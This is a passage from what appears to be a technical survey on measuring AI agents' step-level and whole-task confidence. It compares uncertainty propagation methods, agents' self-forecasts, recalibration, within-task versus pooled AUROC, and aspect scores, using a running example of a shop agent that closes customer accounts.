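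Lin and colleagues also used the expert planner to track what happened after an agent's first error. Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through the episode and Llama about a fifth of the way through, and both stated a confidence of about 0.85 in the action that caused it. In roughly 60% of these episodes, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but Qwen completed the task in only 10% of them and Llama in 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to the steps spent repairing the damage. Game difficulty could also explain part of the result, since agents are more likely both to make an error and to fail in harder games. Predicting failure after the first error would usually have been correct in ALFWorld, but it might be much less accurate with a more generous step limit.

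### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

One alternative to multiplication is to estimate directly how much of the doubt about a decision comes from the decisions before it. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty at each step into two parts. Intrinsic uncertainty is the doubt that remains when everything before the step is fixed. Extrinsic uncertainty is the doubt that the step inherits because earlier decisions could have gone differently. They measure the inherited part with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one decision reduces uncertainty about another:

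H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x) + Σᵢ I(y_t; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, y_{t−1}, x)

Here x is the task, y_t is the decision at step t and H is entropy. Suppose the shop's agent has to choose between refunding a card and issuing store credit. Once it has chosen the card, it may have almost no doubt about how to write the refund call. The call's intrinsic uncertainty is low, but it inherits the doubt about whether the card was the right choice.

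Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every branch of every possible run. UProp approximates it as follows:

1. At the first step, the developer samples ten candidate decisions from the agent.
2. The agent carries out one of them, chosen at random according to its probability, and receives the result.
3. The developer samples ten candidates for the next step and repeats the process until the run ends.
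4. At each step, the probabilities of the sampled decisions give the intrinsic uncertainty.
5. The extrinsic uncertainty depends on how much the alternatives at earlier steps differed from the decisions that the agent carried out. If all ten candidates were nearly identical, later steps inherit little doubt.
6. The developer adds the two parts, adjusts for the length of the run and averages the result over ten runs.

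Duan and colleagues tested the method with five models, using Linux administration tasks from AgentBench and questions from StrategyQA that require several Wikipedia searches. They compared it with seven single-answer methods, averaging each one's scores over the steps. UProp had a mean AUROC of 0.771 on the Linux tasks, against 0.748 for the best of the others, and 0.628 against 0.593 on StrategyQA. Removing the inherited part lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067. For Qwen2.5-72B on the Linux tasks, however, averaging the entropy of each step did slightly better than UProp.

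For the account closure, the procedure would generate about 600 candidate decisions and carry out about 60, so it would need a simulated environment, as full reruns do. UProp also compares decisions by their text, so a disagreement about whether to delete account 4471 or 4417 would appear minor. Finally, the method assumes that the same decisions always produce the same observations, so it doesn't account for an unreliable database.

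### Weighting steps and following their connections

Uncertainty about which account to delete matters more than uncertainty about the wording of an email. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) therefore weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation and sums the results, Σ w_t u_t. It learns the weights with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of states that the developer cannot observe directly. Duan and colleagues point out that this training needs correct answers from the same kind of task, which a team deploying a new agent may not have.

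*TRACER* presents a method that checks a whole conversation for signs of trouble, such as unexpected responses, repetitive loops and illogical use of tools. It gives the most weight to the worst episodes, because an average would let a long series of routine steps hide one serious problem.

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUPA, a method that tracks which steps affect which others. It turns a run into a graph whose nodes are instructions, actions, tool calls and observations. Edges connect each new step to the earlier ones it depends on, and uncertainty passes along them. The connection strength is 0.95 for a repeated action, 0.85 for a response to an error and 0.35 for a step that merely comes next. Connections weaken by a fifth with each further step of distance. A step's score is its own uncertainty plus what it receives from earlier steps. If the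 shop's refund call timed out and the agent sent it again, both the repetition and the error would raise the second call's score, even if the model wrote that call with token probabilities close to 1.

Ma and colleagues compared these methods on six open models and three benchmarks: τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench-2 (command-line tasks) and GAIA (research questions for general assistants). The table shows each method's AUROC for each model, averaged over the benchmarks.

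| Method | Mean over six models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| UProp | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| SAUP | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| TRACER | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| RUPA | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

RUPA had the best average for every model, but not the best result on every benchmark. For GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, for example, UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA 0.577. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of method, since every method varied by more than 0.25 between models while the methods' averages differed by only 0.07. RUPA's own developers ran the comparison.

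Two further tests suggest that the connections themselves are useful. When Ma and colleagues replaced the graph with random connections for MiniMax-M2.7, the AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.681, about the same as with no graph. On the GAIA runs where that model's entropy was lowest, token-based methods were no better than chance, but RUPA still had an AUROC of about 0.85. It could therefore identify many of the failures that low entropy had made look like confident successes.

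RUPA can also help an agent choose actions. On Terminal-Bench-2, Qwen3.5-27B completed 10.5% of tasks when it chose at random among several candidate actions at each step. Choosing the action with the lowest RUPA score raised this to 21.3%, compared with 15.0% for SAUP. But Ma and colleagues measured only how well the scores separate successes from failures. A team that wanted a probability would have to calibrate the scores on its own past runs.

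### A Markov chain of agent states

A model of how runs usually unfold can directly estimate the probability that a run will succeed, and it can allow for repaired errors. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adapts a technique from software reliability engineering that models a run as a Markov chain. The run moves between a few states until it ends in success or failure, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. A developer fits these probabilities to records of past runs.

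The following example uses invented figures and only two states besides success and failure. An agent is "on track" when its steps are working and "confused" when it repeats itself or gets errors.

| Current state | Success next | On track next | Confused next | Failure next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Confused | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Let r₁ be the probability of eventual success for an agent that is on track, and r₂ the probability for one that is confused. Each equals the chance of succeeding on the next move plus the chance of moving to each state times the probability of success from there:

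r₁ = 0.2 + 0.7r₁ + 0.1r₂

r₂ = 0.3r₁ + 0.5r₂

The second equation gives r₂ = 0.6r₁. Substituting this into the first gives 0.24r₁ = 0.2, so r₁ = 0.83 and r₂ = 0.50. With more states, the developer solves the same equations in matrix form, r = (I − Q)⁻¹b, where Q holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and b holds the probability of succeeding on the next move from each of those states.

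Plan confidence would therefore fall from 0.83 to 0.50 when the agent becomes confused and rise again if it recovers. If the developer instead treated confusion as failure, ignoring the chance of recovery, plan confidence for an agent that is on track would be only 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. With a limit of ten steps, an agent that starts on track succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 83% without a limit.

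The model gives the same confidence to every run in the same state, so it can't distinguish an agent that has just become confused for the first time from one that has already been confused five times. A developer can add states to capture such differences, but then has fewer past runs for estimating each probability. Lin and colleagues also note that the results depend on how well the states are chosen. An agent working from the outdated $40 balance would show no sign of confusion, so its plan confidence would be 0.83.

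### Questions and lookups that reduce uncertainty

Adding up or averaging uncertainty across steps can penalize an agent for behaving sensibly. If a user's request to "close my account" is ambiguous, the agent should ask a question. But a question can be worded in many ways, so the model may be less certain about what to write than if it had gone ahead without asking. Oh and colleagues argue that most methods for multi-step tasks make this mistake because they treat every step as a source of uncertainty and ignore what the agent learns.

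Their measurements on τ²-bench show how poorly averaging can work. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 once on each of the 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, and averaged three signals over each run: the negative log-probability of the tokens, their entropy and the agent's stated confidence. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. The higher values for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom are weak evidence, because the model failed only about four of those tasks. In telecom, average uncertainty fell more sharply toward the end of failed runs than of successful ones, which is the opposite of what a warning signal should do.

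Oh and colleagues propose a running total of uncertainty that can go down. It starts with the uncertainty in the user's request. A question or lookup that is grounded in the conversation and the shop's rules subtracts the information it provides about that request. Any other action adds its own uncertainty and that of its result. These other actions include private reasoning and calls that change something, such as refunds and deletions.

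Suppose a customer with two accounts asks to close one, but might actually want to suspend it. The request has four equally likely readings, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The table compares an agent that asks two questions with one that only reasons about the request. Each question resolves 1 bit, each round of reasoning adds 0.1, and the refund adds 0.3, of which 0.1 is for its result. All the figures are invented.

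| Agent that asks | Running total | Agent that only reasons | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the request | 2.0 | Receives the request | 2.0 |
| Asks which account | 1.0 | Considers which account | 2.1 |
| Asks whether to close or suspend it | 0.0 | Considers what the customer wants | 2.2 |
| Sends the refund | 0.3 | Sends the refund | 2.5 |

The agent that asked ends with far less uncertainty than the agent that guessed, but would look more uncertain if we averaged over actions. If the wording of each question carries 0.6 bits of uncertainty, the average over the three actions is 0.47 bits for the agent that asked and 0.13 bits for the one that guessed.

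Oh and colleagues only sketch the proposal and did not test whether it predicts failure. A developer would have to classify every action, which they suggest doing with rules or another language model. The developer would also have to estimate how much information each reply provides, which is difficult for free text. The uncertainty of tool results and user replies is also hard to measure. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's own model to estimate how predictable the simulated customers' messages were, the estimates differed markedly from the true values, although a separate model told to predict the next message came closer in many cases.

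The total also doesn't reflect whether the information is correct. A lookup of the right account counts as well grounded even if the database returns the outdated $40, so the lookup could lower the total just before the deletion.

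## Predicting whether the whole task will succeed

A developer can also estimate confidence in the plan as a whole, rather than combining scores from separate steps. One way is to ask a model for the probability that the task will succeed. Another is to use the outcomes of past runs, either to fit a statistical model or to train the agent to make better forecasts.

### Asking the agent

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to forecast their own success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which usually require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model made each forecast, and it could read the code but not run or change it. In the first version, the copy made its forecast before the run and saw only the task and the existing code. In the second, it made its forecast after the run and also saw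 the proposed change. The third version added an instruction to look for bugs in the change before giving a probability.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean forecast after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
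| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average forecast was far too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

The forecasts made before the run tended to rank tasks better than those made afterward, even though the model had less information. The differences went the same way for all three models but could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for GPT was 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the model's estimate. For a task about dark mode in the web browser qutebrowser, the forecast before the run was 45%, and the reason given was that the exact name of a setting might be hard to find without an outside reference. The forecast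 was 82% after the model had seen a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

Asking the models to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount on successful tasks (0.11) as on failed ones (0.12), and a simple recalibration of its ordinary forecasts did much better, with an error of 0.01. Claude's forecasts fell by 0.08 on successful tasks and 0.16 on failed ones, which suggests that the search found real problems, although this difference could also be chance (p = 0.09). In one case, the ordinary review gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The search for bugs found that another function would still leave out the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. The shop could ask a model to look for reasons why an account closure might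 be incomplete, which could lead it to open the exported file.

Consulting several models helps little if they are all overconfident. Before the run, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task was more likely to succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, which was below its actual success rate. But the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout, so a gate that stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many runs that went on to succeed.

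### Forecasts by position in the run

Lin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for a forecast at every step while it answered 300 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent had at most six steps, and at each one it could search or give its final answer. The success rate below for each step includes only the runs that reached that step.

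| Step | Runs | Success rate | Mean forecast | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.657 | 0.490 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.659 | 0.634 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.680 | 0.842 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.345 | 0.624 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.276 | 0.559 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.453 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and overconfident at the end. Two-thirds of the runs took exactly three steps, and most of those that continued were going badly. The agent lowered its forecasts after step 3, but the success rate among the remaining runs fell much further.

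Overconfidence also grew toward the end in the other three settings that Lin and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% against 66%) but was overconfident from the first step. Its signed gap was +0.245 over the early steps and +0.608 over the late ones, although only 13 forecasts came from late steps. In ALFWorld, the gap rose from −0.117 over the first ten steps to +0.420 over the last ten for Qwen3.5-9B, and from +0.301 to +0.832 for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' step confidence was too low at the same late steps, so a developer who adjusted step confidence and the whole-task forecast in the same direction would make one of them worse.

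### Why recalibration can hide the late error

To measure calibration during a run, Lin and colleagues define the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). The developer records a forecast at each checkpoint in a run, pairs it with the run's final outcome, and calculates the ECE as usual, so a run with six checkpoints counts six times. The 300 HotpotQA runs had 954 checkpoints and a TC-ECE of 0.125. Because this figure pools all the steps, early and late errors partly cancel out.

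Lin and colleagues then recalibrated the forecasts with isotonic regression, which maps them to observed success rates while preserving their order. The TC-ECE fell to 0.028, a nearly perfect score, but the late gaps remained (last column of the table). At step 6, recalibration raised the mean forecast from 0.45 to 0.55, although only 13% of those runs succeeded.

The recalibration failed at late steps because it applied the same correction to a given forecast regardless of the step. The mean forecast was about 0.63 at both step 2 and step 4, but the success rates were 66% and 35%, so no single correction for a forecast of 0.63 can suit both steps. The fitted correction suited the early steps because 855 of the 954 forecasts came from steps 1 to 3.

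A developer can avoid this by recalibrating each checkpoint separately or by using the step number as a second input, but few runs reach the late steps. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap and the number of runs at every step, even where there are too few runs for a reliable ECE. Reporting the worst step's ECE instead would be misleading, because small samples inflate it. When Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecast with the same number of runs at each step, its worst-step ECE was typically 2.2 times its TC-ECE. The agent's ratio was 2.3, so a developer could not have detected the drift from that ratio alone.

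### Comparing a forecast with a step count

A stated forecast is useful to a gate only if it adds information the gate doesn't already have. Lin and colleagues therefore compare the forecast with a baseline that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far.

| Setting | AUROC of the stated forecast | AUROC of the step count |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
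| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, where failing runs tend to be long, the step count ranked runs much better than the stated forecasts did. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance, so a high forecast was a sign of failure. Recalibration reduced Llama's TC-ECE to below 0.001, but only by replacing its forecasts with a nearly constant 11%, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs. The recalibrated forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but ranked runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). For Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, the stated forecasts ranked runs significantly better than the step count, which was no better than chance because the runs were so short and similar.

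A fair baseline uses only the information available when the gate is applied. On HotpotQA, 77% of the three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Adding each run's total length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but that length is not yet available to a gate at step 2.

### How early a forecast becomes useful

The shop needs a good forecast before step 5. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested when forecasts become informative. Five models answered research questions that often required dozens of web searches and page visits, and stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted success with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four token-based signals exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Classifiers that combined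 all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to agents changing their search strategy. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs had at least one detectable change of strategy, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence in a strategy that the agent later abandons is a weak predictor of whether the final answer is correct. In the five steps before the last change, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15, but five steps after it the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

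Forecasts were more useful on command-line tasks, where an action changes files and is harder to abandon than a search. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, forecasts made halfway through had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Closing an account is more like these tasks, because the refund changes what the agent can do next. For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend checking confidence at the end and starting again if it is low, but the shop can't rely on that approach because the account is already closed by the end of a run.

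In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) found a different pattern for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They used the average probability of the tokens for the next movement to forecast success. In simulation, with 500 trials for each set of ten tasks, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then leveled off or worsened. The gap in confidence between successful and failed trials also tended to be widest around the halfway point.

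The late deterioration comes from using confidence in the next action to predict the outcome. A robot that has knocked over a wine bottle may be unable to complete the task but still assign a high probability to its next arm movement. After deleting the wrong account, the shop's agent could write the confirmation email with token probabilities near 1. The robot study and the research study both measured progress as a share of each run's final length, which a gate would have to estimate during the run.

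### Fitting a forecast to past runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, propose Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which predicts success from the token probabilities of a whole run. It summarizes them in 48 features of four kinds:

- How confidence changes from one step to the next.
- How much confidence varies within a step.
- Confidence at the first and last steps.
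- The size of the run, such as its number of steps and tokens.

A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the list of features, and w and b are weights fitted to past successes and failures. One version uses all 48 features, and a reduced version sets many weights to zero. The model is simple because labeled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 runs on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, HTC had a lower average error than neural networks, and its error varied less between repetitions.

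The table compares the reduced version with two alternatives on SimpleQA, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many fields). "Rescaled" means that one fitted parameter adjusts all the scores.

| Dataset | Measure | Stated confidence | Last-step token probability, rescaled | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
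| | AUROC | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | ECE | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| | AUROC | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | ECE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
| | AUROC | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

On the first two datasets, simple rescaling achieved most of the improvement in calibration, and HTC mainly improved ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC greatly improved calibration but barely improved ranking.

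An HTC model fitted to one kind of task can give very wrong probabilities on another. A model fitted to SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, where its ECE was 0.070, compared with 0.082 for a model fitted to HotpotQA. On GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a model fitted to GPQA. A model fitted to the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam about as well as a model fitted to the exam (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its probabilities were much less well calibrated (ECE 0.504 against 0.031). A shop that adopted such a model would have to recalibrate it on its own closures before applying a threshold.

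When HTC was fitted to seven datasets at once, it was better calibrated on GAIA, a task it had not been fitted to, than a version fitted to GAIA itself (ECE of 0.118 against 0.142). However, it was less able to distinguish successes from failures (AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686).

The main HTC experiments scored finished runs. A gate before step 5 would need a version fitted to partial runs, because the most informative single feature was often confidence at the start or end of the run. HTC also requires access to token probabilities. Because its features include the size of the run, it may partly be detecting how hard the task is.

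### Training the agent to forecast

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses reinforcement learning to improve the agent's own forecasts. The agent states a confidence c at every step. When the run ends, with Y = 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step earns the Brier reward:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true probability of success is p and the stated confidence is c, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. For a run with a 30% chance of success, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.43. Xuan and colleagues used a similar reward for confidence in a final answer, but this one scores the confidence at every step against the outcome of the whole run.

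Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded runs in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). The table shows the AUROC of the stated forecasts on new runs. The third column shows the AUROC of a predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column shows the AUROC of the trained forecasts after a regression removes what those two features explain.

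| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | After training, without their effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training clearly improved the forecasts, but in two of the three environments a predictor that ignored them did better. The trained forecasts still contained information beyond step number and length, since their AUROC stayed above 0.6 after removing the effect of both. The WebShop figures are less certain because the test data included only about 20 steps from successful runs.

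The exact form of the reward mattered little. On WebShop, training with any of six confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training without one gave 0.56.

In a second experiment, the agent trained on its own live runs in ALFWorld. The ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 across four versions of the reward, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. But Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rare success was. Failed runs were longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have had an ECE near zero.

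The first three steps are a better test because the step number has almost no predictive value there. AUROC for these steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the most confident 10% of them, the share belonging to successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Estimates this accurate could help decide which tasks to continue, but a gate that relied on them to allow deletions would be wrong at least a third of the time.

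### Hard tasks and failing runs

Forecasts can have a high AUROC because they are lower for hard tasks, even if they don't fall when a particular run is going wrong. To separate the two effects, a developer can run the same task several times and compare the forecasts for successful and failed attempts. The AUROC from these comparisons is the within-task AUROC. The usual figure, the pooled AUROC, compares runs from all tasks.

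Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a failure probability of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9. There are ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

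| Pairs | Number | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 81 | 81 |
| Failure and success on the same task | 18 | 9 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, while the within-task AUROC is 0.50. In general,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, 0.18 in this example. With hundreds of tasks, w becomes tiny. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks or different models, so the pooled figure was almost unaffected by whether a predictor could recognize a failing run.

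On about 80,000 coding-agent runs, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Predictors that used the run itself did far worse within tasks.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

In another collection, with 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. The problem also occurs outside programming. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, knowing only each task's failure rate could give a pooled AUROC of about 0.95. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found that the AUROC for predicting individual outcomes can stay high even when estimates of task difficulty are poor.

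Hathidara's live experiment in ALFWorld shows the same split. Over the first three steps, training raised the AUROC for ranking whole tasks from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, but it did not reliably change the within-task AUROC, which was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterward. The within-task figures come from at most 20 tasks, because only tasks at which the agent both succeeded and failed could be counted. In TextWorld, training improved the within-task AUROC over the first three steps, but only to 0.51.

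Task difficulty may also explain why Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts made before a run ranked runs at least as well as later forecasts did. A forecast made before the run can only reflect the task and the agent's general ability. Each model attempted each task once, so their data cannot show whether the later forecasts identified failing runs.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) show that runs can contain much more information about their outcome than these results suggest. They represented the actions and observations of each run as a path through a numerical space and fitted a separate classifier for each task. These classifiers predicted the outcomes of new runs of the same task with an AUROC of up to 0.95. They also trained a model, Precog-RM, that needs only a few labeled examples for a new task and can make confident predictions long before a run ends. Using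 this model to stop unpromising runs during reinforcement learning cut computation by up to 47.3% with little effect on the trained agent's performance.

A company that closes thousands of accounts has many labeled runs of nearly the same task, and classifiers of this kind worked best under those conditions. Developers of general-purpose agents rarely have such data because their users keep bringing new tasks.

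### A forecast just before the deletion

The shop can use a forecast of task difficulty before step 1. If closures with a disputed balance often fail, the shop can send them to a person before the agent issues a refund. Before step 5, the shop needs to know whether this run has gone wrong, for example because the export is empty.

For that decision, the shop should fit and recalibrate its forecast on past runs as they stood just before the deletion. It should also check that the forecast beats a baseline using request type and the number of steps so far, and that it separates successful runs from failed ones within each request type. These runs should come from a period or test environment in which the gate was not stopping anything. Otherwise, the shop would never learn how the runs with low forecasts would have ended.

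Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a fixed computation budget and found that stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the forecast's within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93. The early predictors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. The shop's threshold would be different because holding a deletion delays it, while a wrong deletion loses data. But whatever the threshold, a forecast with a within-task AUROC near 0.5 cannot help the gate tell failing runs from successful runs of the same task.

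The choice of labels also affects early forecasts. If a developer labels every step of a failed run as a failure, a correct identity check in step 1 counts as a warning sign. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) therefore treats a run as failing only from the first critical error that the agent never corrects. But that error is hard to find. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that different AI judges chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. The newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs by one agent and in all 10 by another.

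Shen and colleagues instead measure the chance of success directly. They restore a failed run to an earlier state, restart the agent from there several times and count how often it succeeds. The results also show the point of no return, after which the agent can no longer complete the task. The shop could do the same with a copy of its systems. Suppose it takes a run with an empty export, restores it to the moment before the deletion and restarts the agent 20 times. If the agent notices the problem and repeats the export in four of those attempts, plan confidence is about 0.20 just before the deletion and zero after it.

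## Separate scores for correctness, completeness and other aspects

A low plan confidence just before the deletion is a reason to hold the call, but it doesn't identify the problem. The export might be empty, the account number might be wrong, or the customer might have wanted a suspension instead. A developer can try to separate these possibilities with aspect scores, which are confidence scores for individual properties of a plan.

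| Aspect | Question | Example of a failure | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is each step in the plan right? | The refund goes to the wrong card | Correct the step |
| Completeness | Does the plan include every step it needs? | Nothing exports the records | Add the step |
| Feasibility | Can the plan reach the goal with the tools and information available? | The export tool cannot read archived orders | Find another plan or stop |
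| Clarity of the request | Does the request determine what the user wants? | The customer has two accounts | Ask the customer |

Suppose the agent's plan leaves out the export, but its other five steps name the right account and amount. A correctness score should be high, even though the plan would destroy records the shop meant to keep.

The boundaries between aspects depend on their definitions. A reviewer could also call the deletion itself incorrect because no export comes before it, so a developer has to decide whether to judge each step alone or in light of the earlier ones. Completeness depends on what the task requires, and the five-step plan would be complete if the shop had no duty to keep the records. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) uses a different division for robots, with separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and semantic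 conflict.

### Combining aspect scores

The limits on the probability that several steps all succeed also apply to separate aspects of a plan. If a plan has a 0.9 probability of being correct and a 0.8 probability of being complete, the probability that it is both lies between 0.7 and 0.8. It is 0.8 if every complete plan is also correct, 0.7 if no plan is both incorrect and incomplete, and 0.72 if the two aspects are independent. If the shop requires a probability of 0.75, the two scores alone are not enough to determine whether the plan passes.

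Adding 0.95 for feasibility and 0.85 for clarity widens the range to between 0.50 and 0.80.

Data on past plans can narrow the range of possible joint probabilities. If 85% of the correct plans were also complete, and a new plan has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the chain rule gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 that it is both.

Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, use a similar idea. They estimate a robot plan's uncertainty as

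U = 1 − α₁(1 − α₂A)p + α₃F

where A is the ambiguity of the request, p is the expected success rate, F is how unfamiliar the task is, and the α values are adjustable weights. With α₁ = α₂ = 1 and α₃ = 0, an ambiguity of 0.2 and a success rate of 0.9 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Yin and colleagues train the success estimate only on clear requests, so multiplying it by the probability of a clear request doesn't assume that the two are independent. It does assume that ambiguous requests fail.

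In kitchen and tabletop experiments, the combined score tracked success more closely than existing methods did. This is evidence that scoring aspects can help a developer build a better overall score, but it doesn't show that a gate benefits from using the aspect scores separately. *LBAP* (2024) also combines its aspects, a feasibility score and the model's own probabilities for candidate robot plans.

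Many evaluations average their aspect scores instead, which can hide a serious failure. *Agent Seer* (2026) averages scores for whether a tool was needed, the choice of tools, their order and their arguments. An incorrect argument value also sets the scores for its type, format and relevance to zero, so that one critical error pulls down the argument score. But if a turn consists of one deletion call with the wrong account number, the argument score is 2/6, or 0.33. Since order doesn't apply to a single call, the average is still (1 + 1 + 0.33)/3 = 0.78.

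*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids this problem by counting a run as correct only if it used every required tool, gave valid arguments and produced a complete response, which is the safer rule for a deletion.

### How researchers label each aspect

An aspect score needs labels of its own, because the outcome of a run doesn't show which aspect failed. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, calculate four labels by comparing a plan with a verified reference plan:

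- **Tool selection** is 1 minus the number of missing and unneeded tools, divided by the number of tools in the reference.
- **Parameter structure** is the average score of the calls. A call scores 1 if it has exactly the expected argument names, 0.5 if it has extra ones and 0 if any are missing.
- **Sequence accuracy** is the share of positions in the reference at which the plan has the same tool.
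- **Query coverage** is the share of the reference's tools that appear in the plan.

The table applies these formulas to three faulty plans for the account closure.

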